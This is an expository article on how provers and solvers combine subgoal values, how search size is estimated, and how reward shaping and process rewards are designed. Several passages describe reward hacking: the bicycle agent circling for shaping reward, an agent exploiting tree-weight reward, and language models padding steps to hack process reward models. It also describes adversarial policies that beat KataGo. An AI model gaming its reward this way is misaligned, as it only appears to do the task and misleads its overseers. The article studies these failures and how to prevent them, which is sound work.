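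Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all the subgoals succeed only if the subgoals are independent. If X's subgoals all depend on the same idea, they will succeed or fail together, and the chance of proving all three is 0.8. If no two of them fail on the same attempt, their 20% failure rates add up to 60%, and the chance is only 0.4. Y's chance of 0.6 lies between these figures, so the better tactic depends on how the failures are related, which can't be determined from the individual probabilities. Both kinds of dependence are plausible, since similar subgoals tend to defeat a prover together, while subgoals that share search time can leave too little for each other.

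### How theorem provers combine subgoals

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, used the product. Their system has a policy that proposes tactics and a critic, which estimates the probability that the system can prove a given goal. In each round, the search picks a tactic for the theorem and then a tactic for every subgoal it leaves, and so on down to goals it has not yet tried. Solving all of these leaves would complete the proof. The system tries new tactics at each leaf and gives the leaf a value of 1 if it has solved it, 0 if it has run out of valid tactics, and the critic's estimate otherwise. The value of a goal g under tactic t is then

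$$v(g) = \prod_{c \,\in\, \text{children}(g,t)} v(c).$$

If the leaves have values 1, 0.1 and 0.5, the theorem gets their product, 0.05. The search averages these values over its visits to each tactic and uses the averages to decide where to go next. Lample and colleagues say they assume independence for simplicity.

They follow all the subgoals at once because a search that follows one path at a time can neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. In a product, one zero is enough to rule out the tactic, but the zero appears only after the search has run out of tactics for the impossible subgoal. Until then, a score of 0.9 from the critic for that subgoal barely lowers the product.

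The critic's training target for unfinished goals also matters. Lample and colleagues trained it to predict 1 for solved goals, 0 for dead ends, and the search's own average value for goals that remained open. On a set of mathematical identities, the system proved 78.1%. When they set the target for open goals to 0, it proved 63.1%, which was worse than the 65.6% it proved with no critic at all. A target of 0 is too low, since a goal may be open only because the search ran out of time. Without a critic, the system gave every open leaf 0.5, so a partial proof with k open leaves scored 0.5^k, and the search favoured proofs with fewer goals left. On unseen theorems from Metamath, a formal system with a large library of human-written proofs, the two critics tied at 57.4%, against 52.2% without one.

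The full system proved 72.4% of the unseen Metamath theorems in up to 32 attempts each, compared with 61.2% for a version trained only on human proofs. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, it reached 41.0% in Lean, while the best earlier system reached 36.6%.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also works in Lean, uses the worst case. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, gave it a reward of −1 for each tactic. The return from a state is normally the sum of the rewards until the proof is finished. When a tactic leaves several independent subgoals, the return at the AND node is instead

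$$G = \min_i G_i,$$

where G_i is the return of subgoal i. This is minus the number of tactics in the longest branch. Counting the opening tactic, X scores −6 and Y scores −13. AlphaProof would therefore learn to value X more highly, even though the proof through X contains 16 tactics and the one through Y only 13.

Hubert and colleagues call the sum a natural alternative, but they chose the minimum because it encourages the agent to split a goal into subgoals of balanced difficulty. For example, if a goal takes 12 steps, the sum is the same whether a tactic divides it into 6 and 6 or into 11 and 1, but the longest branch is 6 in one case and 11 in the other. The minimum also removes the incentive to split off trivial cases, which was a weakness of rewarding solved subtrees by weight. Proving a statement separately for the number 1 doesn't shorten the hard branch, and the split itself adds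 a tactic. The drawback is that extra subgoals don't lower the score as long as none is longer than the longest branch, so the score rewards shallow proofs, which are not necessarily short.

Since only the hardest subgoal counts, a prover could halve the length of an easier branch without changing the parent's value. Work on easier branches still affects learning, because AlphaProof's network also learns to predict the return of each subgoal in a completed proof.

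The search uses a related rule to decide which subgoal to work on. It converts the estimated return V into a score

$$Q = \gamma^{-V-1},$$

where γ is 0.99, so that goals with fewer steps left score closer to 1. At an OR node it favours a high Q. At an AND node it replaces Q with 1 − Q, which sends it to the unproven subgoal that looks hardest, and adds a bonus for subgoals it has rarely visited. Starting with the hardest subgoal makes sense because if it turns out to be impossible, any time spent on the others is wasted.

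At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of gold. On a benchmark of past non-geometry Olympiad problems, AlphaProof proved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one processor per problem, and 58.3% when it could also train on variants of each problem, using 500 processor-days. Even with that much compute, Hubert and colleagues report that it proved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. These results are for the whole system, so it is unclear how much taking the minimum of the subgoal values contributed.

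*QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese et al., 2025) also multiplies the values of subgoals, but it gives a goal that needs n more steps the value γⁿ, with γ between 0 and 1. Multiplying these values adds the steps. With γ = 0.9, a base case that needs one step has value 0.9, an induction step that needs five has value 0.59, and the product is 0.53, or 0.9⁶. The subgoals don't have to succeed independently, because the lengths of known proofs add up whether or not they do. In the earlier example, X's subgoals have a combined value of 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21 and Y's have 0.9¹² = 0.28, so Y is better, as it is under the sum.

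The training target for a goal s is

$$V'(s) = \max_a \; \gamma \prod_{s' \in f(s,a)} V(s'),$$

where f(s, a) is the set of subgoals that tactic a leaves. The formula has no separate reward term. When a tactic finishes a goal, the set is empty, the product of no numbers is 1, and the goal gets the value γ. The system can therefore learn from a finished subproof even if the rest of the proof fails. It also can't profit from creating extra subgoals, because every value is at most 1 and another factor can never raise the product.

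Sanchez-Stern and colleagues tested their system on theorems from Coq projects. It proved 21.4% of them, against 19.8% for Proverbot9001, an earlier tool that follows the tactics to which its network assigns the highest probability. On theorems that both tools proved within the same search budget, the new system's proofs averaged 5.86 tactics instead of 7.87, and its search took 27% fewer steps. Guiding the search with the learned values had a larger effect than training on subproofs. In a simple search that always expands the most promising node, using these values instead of tactic probabilities increased the number of proved theorems by 22%. Training on subproofs does not seem to account for most of the gain, since in a smaller test on a verified compiler the system proved 103 theorems with it and 99 without it.

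*Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a prover, built from language models, that proposes its own subgoals. The prover's objective adds λ times the reward for solving the current subgoal to the reward for solving the theorem, but the proof may not need these subgoals. If λ were 0.1 and discounting were negligible, twenty trivial lemmas would earn 2 points and the theorem would earn 1. Lean still has to accept the final proof, so trivial lemmas could waste search but could not get a false theorem accepted. Bourbaki solved 26 problems from PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier model of its size.

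### Proof numbers and proof cost

Game solvers have combined subgoal values since long before these provers. Proof-number search, which dates from 1994, gives each node a proof number. Čížek, Balko and Schmid (2025), in *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, define it as a lower bound on the number of leaves that the solver must still settle in order to prove the node. A new leaf starts at 1. It drops to 0 if the solver proves it, and becomes infinite if the solver refutes it. As *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) sets out, the proof number of a larger subtree is

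$$pn(\text{AND}) = \sum_c pn(c), \qquad pn(\text{OR}) = \min_c pn(c).$$

Each node also has a disproof number, which measures how much work it would take to refute the node. This number is the sum of the children's disproof numbers at an OR node and the minimum at an AND node, because one failed requirement is enough to refute an AND node.

At first, tactic X would have a proof number of 3 and tactic Y a proof number of 1, so the search would start with Y. If the only continuation of Y left four new subgoals, Y's proof number would rise to 4 and the search would switch to X. At an AND node, the search goes to the child with the lowest disproof number, the one that looks easiest to refute. This is close to how AlphaProof starts with the hardest subgoal, and has the same justification.

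Čížek and colleagues used proof numbers to solve positions of Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game in which players take turns connecting spots and a player who cannot move loses. On 1,024 processor cores, their solver ran 332.9 times as fast as an ordinary sequential search. It settled 42 new starting positions, nearly doubling the number of known outcomes. The new results all agree with a 1991 conjecture about which player wins.

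A proof number counts every open leaf equally, whether the leaf needs one more step or a million. Wu, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaZero-Based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving*, therefore trained a network to estimate the remaining work. They started from AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, and replaced its prediction of the winner with a measure of how quickly a solver can settle the position. Solvers that used the new network solved more problems in Gomoku (five in a row) and in Killall-Go, a variant of Go in which White wins by keeping any group of stones alive.

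A prediction of the winner is a poor guide for a solver because it does not distinguish between winning moves, one of which may take ten nodes to prove and another ten million. The training data is also a problem, because self-play produces mostly good moves, but a solver must answer every reply, including terrible ones. Wu, Guei and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks of this kind evaluated a position incorrectly after two meaningless stones were added.

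Their version of the Proof Cost Network predicts the logarithm of the number of nodes needed, so adding its predictions at an AND node gives the wrong total. If two replies need 1,000 nodes each, they need 2,000 together. The base-10 logarithm of 2,000 is about 3.3, but adding the two replies' logarithms gives 6.

To deal with unfamiliar positions, they kept training the network while the solver was running, using games that started from positions the solver had just reached. Solved positions got a cost of zero, and the losing side in these games prefers moves with a high cost, so it tended to steer towards positions that were still unsolved. On 16 openings of 7×7 Killall-Go, the solver visited 21.69% as many nodes as a version with a fixed network and took 23.54% of the time. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) still includes the network in its description of the best solver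 for that game. The win rate can still be useful to a solver. *Expected Work Search* (2024) combines it with an estimate of proof size, and solved 5×5 Go under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier position.

### Why an average cannot certify the worst case

In all these systems, a bad subgoal value can waste time but can't make the system accept a false result, because the prover or solver still has to close every branch. If the designer instead accepts a strategy because of its score on sampled cases, nothing else will check the cases the sample missed.

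Suppose a strategy fails in one case out of every 1,000, and the designer tests it on 1,000 random cases, drawn independently. The probability that all of them succeed is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

So the strategy gets a perfect score 37% of the time. Its true average is 99.9%, and the sample estimates that well, but the strategy still fails the objective. Using the worst result in the sample instead of the average does not help, because both are perfect if the sample contains no failures.

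Rarer failures require larger samples. If 1% of cases fail, 300 draws give a 95% chance of catching a failure. If one case in 1,000 fails, the same chance requires 3,000 draws. If the strategy loses on just one line of play out of 10²⁰, it requires about 3 × 10²⁰ draws, which is more work than checking every line once.

Training on the average has a similar weakness. Fixing the one failing case in 1,000 would raise the average by 0.001. With 1,000 sampled cases, the standard error of the estimate is also about 0.001, so the improvement is no larger than the noise. A change that fixed two common failures and introduced a rare new one would look like progress, even though the strategy would still fail the objective.

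The best-known example is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. KataGo was strong on average, but that average was taken over a different set of opponents.

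The weakness survived in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these protected against known attacks, but none held up against attackers newly trained to defeat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same basic strategy as the old ones. Repeated training against new attackers comes closest to optimizing the worst case, since each round searches for failures instead of waiting for a random game to produce one, but the attackers a program has trained against are still only a sample of those it could face.

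## Estimating how much of a search is left

Random sampling can estimate totals, including the size of a search that nobody has run yet, though it is a poor way to find rare failures. The size of a search is hard to guess. In *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, Knuth (1975) recalled waiting all night for a program's output and then discovering that it would take about a million centuries.

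### Following one random path

Knuth was writing about backtracking, a search that builds a solution one choice at a time and goes back whenever it gets stuck. His estimator follows a single random path down the tree. It starts at the root, counts the root's children (d₀), picks one at random, counts that node's children (d₁), and continues until it reaches a leaf, a node with no children. The estimated number of nodes is

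$$C = 1 + d_0 + d_0 d_1 + d_0 d_1 d_2 + \dots$$

For example, if the root has 3 children and the chosen child has 4, the estimate for the second level is 12 nodes, which would be correct if the other two children also had 4 each.

Nodes at the same depth usually have different numbers of children, but the estimate is still unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Take any node at depth k, and let d₀ to d_{k−1} be the numbers of children of the nodes above it on its path from the root. The walk reaches this node with probability 1/(d₀d₁…d_{k−1}), and when it does, it adds d₀d₁…d_{k−1} to the estimate, so the node's average contribution is 1. Summing over all nodes gives the size of the tree. The same walk can estimate running time if each contribution is multiplied by the time spent at that node, or the number of leaves if only leaves are counted.

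A single estimate can still be far off. For example, suppose each split in a binary tree produces one leaf and one node that splits again, until the last split produces two leaves at depth 10. The tree has 10 splits and 11 leaves, or 21 nodes. A walk that ends at depth d gives the estimate 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d = 2^{d+1} − 1. Half of all walks end at depth 1 and give 3, a quarter give 7, and an eighth give 15. One in 512 reaches the bottom and gives 2,047. The estimates average exactly 21, but seven out of eight walks give less, and the standard deviation is about 109.

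This matters if a designer uses the estimates to choose between search methods, which is one of the uses Knuth proposed. Suppose another method builds a perfectly balanced tree of 15 nodes, so every walk gives an estimate of 15. With one walk for each method, the 21-node tree will look smaller three times out of four.

Knuth's largest test was a search for the longest tour a knight can make on a chessboard without crossing its own path. The search tree has 3,137,317,290 nodes. His first ten estimates ranged from 311 to 58,736,818,301. After 100 walks the average was about 1.65 billion, roughly half the true size, but after 1,000 walks it was 3,123,375,511, an error of less than half a per cent. Knuth wondered whether this was unusually good luck. It probably was, because the standard deviation in his first 100 walks was 6.7 billion, which implies a standard error of about 7% of the true size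 for 1,000 walks.

None of the 1,000 walks got beyond level 27, so the estimate for every deeper level was zero. Those levels contain almost ten million nodes, including the longest tours, which have 35 moves. The sample still gave a good estimate of the amount of work.

The walk can choose among children with unequal probabilities. If it chooses a child with probability p, multiplying by 1/p instead of by the number of children keeps the estimate unbiased. Knuth proved that if each probability is proportional to the size of the child's subtree, every walk gives exactly the right answer. In the 21-node tree, the root's children have subtrees of 1 and 19 nodes, so the walk should choose the leaf with probability 1/20. If it chooses the leaf, the estimate is 1 + 20 = 21. Setting these probabilities requires already knowing the subtree sizes, but rough guesses of them can still reduce the variance.

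The method does not apply directly to branch-and-bound, because the shape of the search tree depends on when the solver finds good solutions, and a single walk cannot determine that. Knuth suggested guessing the optimal value and then estimating the work needed to verify it.

### Progress measures inside a solver

A running solver can use the finished part of its search tree to estimate how much is left. SCIP, an academic branch-and-bound solver, computes four progress measures this way.

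The oldest is the gap between the cost of the incumbent, U, and the lowest cost that any open node might still allow, L. Hendel, in *event_estim.c*, the source file for SCIP's progress estimates, computes the closed gap as

$$1 - \frac{|U - L|}{\max(|U|, |L|)}.$$

The gap limits how much better the optimum can be than the incumbent, but it is much less informative about the remaining work. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 7.0* describes searches in which the gap is 99% closed after a few seconds and the last 1% takes most of the running time. The gap also depends on costs that don't affect the search. With an incumbent of 9 and a lower bound of 8.33, it is 93% closed. Adding a fixed charge of 1,000 to every possible plan raises this to 99.9% but leaves the search tree unchanged.

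Tree weight ignores costs. In a binary tree, it is

$$T = \sum_{\text{finished leaves}} 2^{-\text{depth}},$$

which is the earlier shared-weight score for solved subtrees, with every split equal. T is also the probability that a random walk of Knuth's kind would end at a leaf the solver has already finished. It never falls, and it reaches 1 when the search is complete.

Leaf frequency is the share of visited nodes that are finished leaves, with a small correction. For ℓ finished leaves among n visited nodes, it is

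$$F = \frac{\ell - \tfrac12}{n}.$$

A complete binary search with ℓ leaves has 2ℓ − 1 nodes, so F ends at exactly 1/2. Before that, if m nodes are still open, n equals 2ℓ − 1 + m, and the formula becomes

$$F = \frac12 \cdot \frac{2\ell - 1}{2\ell - 1 + m}.$$

Leaf frequency therefore depends only on the number of open nodes relative to finished leaves. Like a proof number, it counts every open node equally.

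In the 21-node tree, both measures depend heavily on the order of the search. One solver starts with the shallow leaves and has finished those at depths 1, 2 and 3. Another goes straight to the bottom and has finished only the two leaves at depth 10.

| Search order | Nodes visited | True share | Tree weight | Leaf frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow leaves first | 6 of 21 | 29% | 0.875 | 0.417 |
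| Straight to the bottom | 12 of 21 | 57% | 0.002 | 0.125 |

The simplest way to estimate tree size from a progress measure is to divide the number of visited nodes by the measure. Using tree weight gives an estimate of about 7 nodes for the first solver and 6,144 for the second. The second solver has done twice as much of the work, but its tree weight is less than one four-hundredth of the first solver's.

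The sum of subtree gaps (SSG) is a version of the gap designed to reflect all the open parts of the tree. When the solver finds a new incumbent, each open node becomes the root of its own subtree, and the measure adds up the gaps of these subtrees. Suppose the incumbent has a value of 100 and four subtrees have lower bounds of 90, 95, 98 and 99. Their gaps are 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, which add up to 0.18. If the solver finishes the last three subtrees, the ordinary gap stays at 0.10, because the first subtree still determines it, but the sum falls by 44%. SCIP rescales the sum at each new incumbent so that the measure doesn't jump. The rescaled measure starts at 1 and falls to 0.

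SCIP can also forecast from the recent trend in a measure. If tree weight is 0.30 and has been rising by 0.0001 per finished leaf, the forecast is 7,000 more leaves. The trend is a running average that counts recent changes more heavily. When the measure is trending away from its final value, Hendel's code assumes that the finished tree will have twice as many nodes as the solver has visited so far.

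### How accurate the estimates are

Hendel, Anderson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Estimating the Size of Branch-and-Bound Trees* that no fast (polynomial-time) method can approximate tree size within a factor of 2 for general problems with yes-or-no variables, unless P = NP. It is not known whether P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

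Such a limit is plausible because, for some problems, even a rough estimate of the tree's size would reveal whether a logical formula can be true. That question is as hard as any whose answers are quick to check. Suppose a problem combines a formula with a puzzle that takes an enormous number of nodes to search, and the solver works on the formula first. Any way of making the formula true gives a solution good enough for the solver to discard the puzzle unsearched. If the formula can't be true, the solver has to search the whole puzzle, which makes the tree vastly larger.

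This limit applies to the hardest cases, and estimates can still be useful on ordinary ones. Hendel and colleagues trained and tested estimators on two public collections of optimization problems, MIPLIB and Coral. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. It took all the individual measures as inputs. On problems not used in training, its estimates were on average within a factor of 3 of the true size, even early in the search. On six further collections, each made up of similar problems, its estimates were within a factor of 2 on average over the whole search.

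The SCIP documentation gives a smaller comparison based on 3,012 records from searches on 91 problems. The averages in the table are geometric means, and a factor of 1 would be a perfect estimate. The direct method treats the measure as the fraction of the search completed, and the forecast uses the measure's trend.

| Measure | Average error, direct | Average error, forecast | Direct estimates within a factor of 2 |
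|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.5 | – | 82% |
| Tree weight | 2.2 | 2.4 | 69% |
| Leaf frequency | 2.8 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Sum of subtree gaps | 6.3 | 3.0 | 63% |
| Closed gap | 9.4 | 3.3 | 50% |

Half of the estimates based on the gap were within a factor of 2, so the average of 9.4 comes from very large errors in the other half. Following the trend removes much of this error, probably because a search that has closed 99% of the gap is no longer treated as almost finished if the gap has stopped shrinking.

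The ranking also depends on how one measures the error. The sum of subtree gaps had a slightly lower squared error in the completed fraction than tree weight (0.068 against 0.074), but its estimates of tree size were much worse. If a search is 1% complete and a measure puts it at 0.1%, the squared error is tiny, but the estimated tree is ten times too large. Such errors matter most early in a long search, when a user most needs the estimate.

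SCIP's documentation warns that the figures are not representative beyond these 91 problems and that the ranking may change substantially on other data. Almost all of the 91 problems took the solver less than 100 seconds. In addition, the random forest's training data include only searches that finished, because the true size of the tree is otherwise unknown. For a search too large to finish, the forest has to extrapolate from easier problems.

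### Displays and restarts

Since version 7.0, SCIP has used these measures to estimate the completed share of the search, which it displays next to the gap. The default estimate is a weighted average, 0.37T + 0.63(1 − SSG). Hendel's code replaces it with a random forest if the user supplies one. Unlike the weighted average, the forest's estimate can decrease during the search.

The other use of these estimates is to decide when to restart the search. *Clairvoyant Restarts in Branch-and-Bound Search Using Online Tree-Size Estimation* introduced a rule for abandoning a search tree when the estimated remainder is too large. SCIP 7.0 finishes at least 1,000 leaves, then restarts if the search is less than 2% complete according to a forecast based on tree weight. By default, it restarts at most once. Hendel's code also requires 50 such estimates in a row, so one bad forecast can't trigger a restart.

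Restarts made SCIP 10% faster on the harder problems in its developers' test set and 2% faster overall. On average, the solver visited fewer nodes even counting the trees from both before and after the restart. It keeps the solutions it has found, the constraints it has derived and its record of which variables were useful to branch on, so it makes better decisions the second time. An estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to help decide whether to restart. If the true tree is 500 times as large as the part already searched, an estimate of 200 times leads to the same decision.

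Progress measures could also help researchers compare solvers on problems that none of them can finish, which is why Maher and colleagues want them. But one solver might finish a larger share of its tree by the time limit only because its tree is different. Tree weight would rank the solvers wrongly in the 21-node example, even though the trees are identical.

### What happens when tree weight is the reward

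A wrong number on a progress display does not affect the search, and a wrong restart wastes time. The solver is not rewarded for raising the number in either case, but a learning agent rewarded for increases in tree weight would have an incentive to raise it. The agent could also control both the order of the search and the shape of the tree.

In a fixed tree, the agent would close shallow leaves first. In the 21-node tree, it would earn 87.5% of the reward by closing the first three leaves, which requires visiting only 6 nodes, and the remaining 12.5% by visiting the other 15. In a larger tree, an agent with a time limit would leave the deep nodes until last and probably never reach them, although most of the work might be there.

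Letting the agent choose the branches makes this worse, because it can split off easy cases, as the theorem prover could. Suppose a company has to choose one of 1,024 suppliers. The solver has already found the cheapest but must still prove that it is the cheapest, and it can rule out any group of up to 8 suppliers in one step. One branching rule splits off a single supplier at a time. Another splits the remaining suppliers in half and searches depth-first. The table compares the two rules after 20 nodes.

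| Branching rule | Tree weight | Leaf frequency | Suppliers ruled out | Nodes in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier at a time | 0.999 | 0.475 | 10 | 2,033 |
| Equal halves | 0.063 | 0.375 | 64 | 255 |

An agent that earned tree weight under a 20-node limit would learn the first rule, whose tree is eight times as large. Leaf frequency would favour the same rule, because removing one supplier at a time leaves only one open node. Without a time limit, both rules would eventually earn a total of 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the smaller tree. Discounting later rewards would make it prefer the first rule again.

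In SCIP, tree weight works reasonably well because the branching rule is not designed to raise it. The accuracy figures come from trees built by that rule, so they do not show how accurate the measure is on trees built by an agent trained on it. In the supplier example, weighting each group by its number of suppliers would rank the rules correctly, giving the first 1% and the second 6% after 20 nodes.

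## Paying for steps towards the goal

Rewarding an agent for each increase in tree weight is a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to a task whose original reward comes only at the end. Shaping gives the agent feedback long before its first success. It can also change what the agent learns to do, as in the standard example of learning to ride a bicycle.

### Riding in circles

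In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. Because an untrained agent would almost never reach the target by chance, they also rewarded it for getting closer. They did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gains on the target, loses nothing for each metre it moves away, and ends the ride when it arrives. Going straight to a target 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 10 metres across brings the bicycle about 10 metres closer and then takes it the same distance away, so each lap earns about 10 points. After about 100 laps the agent has earned as much as it would have by arriving, and it can keep circling to earn more. A bonus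 of 10,000 points for arriving only raises the break-even point to about 1,100 laps.

Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, can hide the problem. If each metre ridden multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.999, the straight ride is worth 632 points without the bonus, and endless circling is worth about 318. With a factor of 0.9999, the straight ride is worth 952 and circling about 3,180. The discount factor, which most designers choose for technical reasons, would therefore determine whether the bicycle rides to the goal or keeps circling.

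The obvious repair is to charge for retreat at the same rate. Each lap then earns 10 points and loses 10.

### Potential functions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which attaches a number to each state. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the target. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

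$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor per step. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever function the designer picks.

The proof is a telescoping sum. If the agent passes through states s₀ to s_T, its extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

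Every potential in between cancels, because it is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted with the same discount when the agent leaves. If Φ is 0 in every final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that never ends, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) goes to 0 as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, which gives the same result.

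Without discounting, every route that takes the bicycle to the target now earns exactly 1,000 extra points, however many laps it includes. With discounting, standing still earns points at every step but has no advantage over riding to the target. If γ is 0.99, a bicycle standing still 1,000 metres away earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 extra points per step. If it stays there forever, those points have a discounted value of 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, the same as the extra points for riding to the target. The reward for arriving therefore determines which is better.

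The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but in a discounted task the sum doesn't telescope without it. This omission is why discounting favoured splitting off one supplier at a time. The agent's reward was the plain increase in tree weight, so early increases were worth more than late ones.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any step reward without this form will change the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment may still find such a reward that is harmless there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

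### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the best policy, not how long an agent takes to find it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied agents that keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. He proved that shaping such an agent's rewards has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding the potential to its initial Q-values. Either way, the agent makes the same updates throughout training.

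The potential is therefore a first guess, and the better the guess, the more it helps. If Φ(s) were exactly the best total reward obtainable from s, the shaped reward would be 0 for a best action and negative for any other, so the agent could choose a best action by looking one step ahead. If Φ rises on the way into a dead end, the agent will explore the dead end first and then have to unlearn its preference for it.

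A second gap arises when attempts stop early. The proof needs a potential of 0 at the end, but if a designer rewards progress until the time runs out, the agent keeps γ^TΦ(s_T). In the supplier example, the agent that had split off ten suppliers would keep 0.999 points when it hit the limit of 20 nodes. If Φ came from a trained network, the agent would also keep any overestimate, which would reward it for finding states that the network overrates.

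Resetting Φ to 0 at the cutoff fixes both problems, because the agent then loses all the reward it received for progress. But this also gives all failures the same total reward again, so GRPO would learn nothing from a group of failures. This kind of shaping can help only if the training method credits individual steps. Designers of training methods for language models have either credited individual steps or given up the guarantee.

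### Crediting steps of reasoning

A language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out a series of steps. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores individual steps. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) list two usual sources of explicit process rewards: annotations that mark each step as right or wrong, and success rates over sampled completions.

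A program can estimate a step's value by cutting the solution off after that step and having a model finish it many times. The share of completions that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from there. If 8 of 20 completions succeed when they start just before a step, and 14 of 20 succeed when they start just after it, the step has raised the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7.

That difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.15, so a step half as good would be hard to tell from noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 180 completions at each point, or nearly 4,000 for a solution of twenty steps. Designers therefore often train a network, called a process reward model, to predict step scores.

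Rewarding each step by the chance of success gives very different results from rewarding it by the change in that chance. A model that restates an easy problem ten times, with a 0.9 chance of success throughout, would earn 9 points if rewarded for the chance and nothing if rewarded for the change. The changes also telescope, so they add up to the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the initial chance. Rewarding the change is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential.

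The remaining choice is whose chance of success to measure. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed using a separate model, which they called the prover. The policy π writes the steps, and the prover μ finishes the solution from each point. The credit for taking step a in state s is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)\big),$$

where Q is a model's chance of success after the step, V is its chance before the step, and α sets how much the prover's progress counts.

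A policy's own chance of success is often a poor measure of its steps. If the policy never solves a problem, that chance is 0 before and after every step, as Prakash and Buvanesh saw in their path search. If it can recover from any mistake, a bad step doesn't lower the chance. A good prover succeeds sometimes but can't recover from every mistake, so the quality of a step affects whether it succeeds. Setlur and colleagues found that the prover could even be weaker than the policy.

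But the step that helps the prover most may not help the policy most. For example, method A might give the prover a 0.6 chance of success and the policy a 0.2 chance, while method B gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Without V^μ, which is the same for both, B scores 0.75 to A's 0.5 when α is 0.5, but A scores 2.0 to B's 1.0 when α is 3. The telescoping argument doesn't prevent this, because each step gets credit only for its own progress and not for later losses.

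Setlur and colleagues trained networks to predict progress under a prover and compared them with networks that scored only complete answers. Using the progress scores to guide a search over partial solutions raised accuracy by more than 8% and made the search 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, the progress scores made training 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones.

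### Sum or minimum

Many process reward models score how good a step looks, not how much it changed the chance of success. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the discounted rewards that follow a decision. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) identified adding up such scores as the main reason that language models learn to hack process reward models, and proposed using the lowest future score instead.

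The table shows two invented solutions. One is short and correct, and the other consists of ten safe remarks and a fatal error.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Padded, with an error | 0.95 ten times, then 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.1 |

The sum gives the padded solution a much higher score. Under the minimum, extra steps can't raise the score, and one bad step ruins it. AlphaProof's worst-case rule for subgoals has a similar effect.

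In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost at once. Training with the minimum matched the performance of training on verified final answers in about 30% as many steps. They got their best model by also using verified answers for about 10% of the training.

Some verified answers are worth keeping because a model rewarded only for its minimum score could learn to say very little. A single harmless sentence that scores 0.95 has a higher minimum than the correct solution in the table. The minimum is also sensitive to false alarms. If the evaluator wrongly gives a low score to 2% of good steps, and these errors are independent, 64% of correct 50-step solutions will contain at least one such score. One low score among 50 would barely change a sum or an average.

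A designer can safely add up rewards for changes in the chance of success, because each loss cancels an earlier gain. If the designer rounded the losses up to zero, the model could keep collecting reward by repeatedly spoiling and repairing its solution, much as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

### Partial credit when every attempt fails

Measuring progress under a prover still requires a prover that sometimes succeeds, and for the hardest problems there may not be one. How to give graded credit to failed attempts without destabilising the rest of training is an open problem, according to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026).

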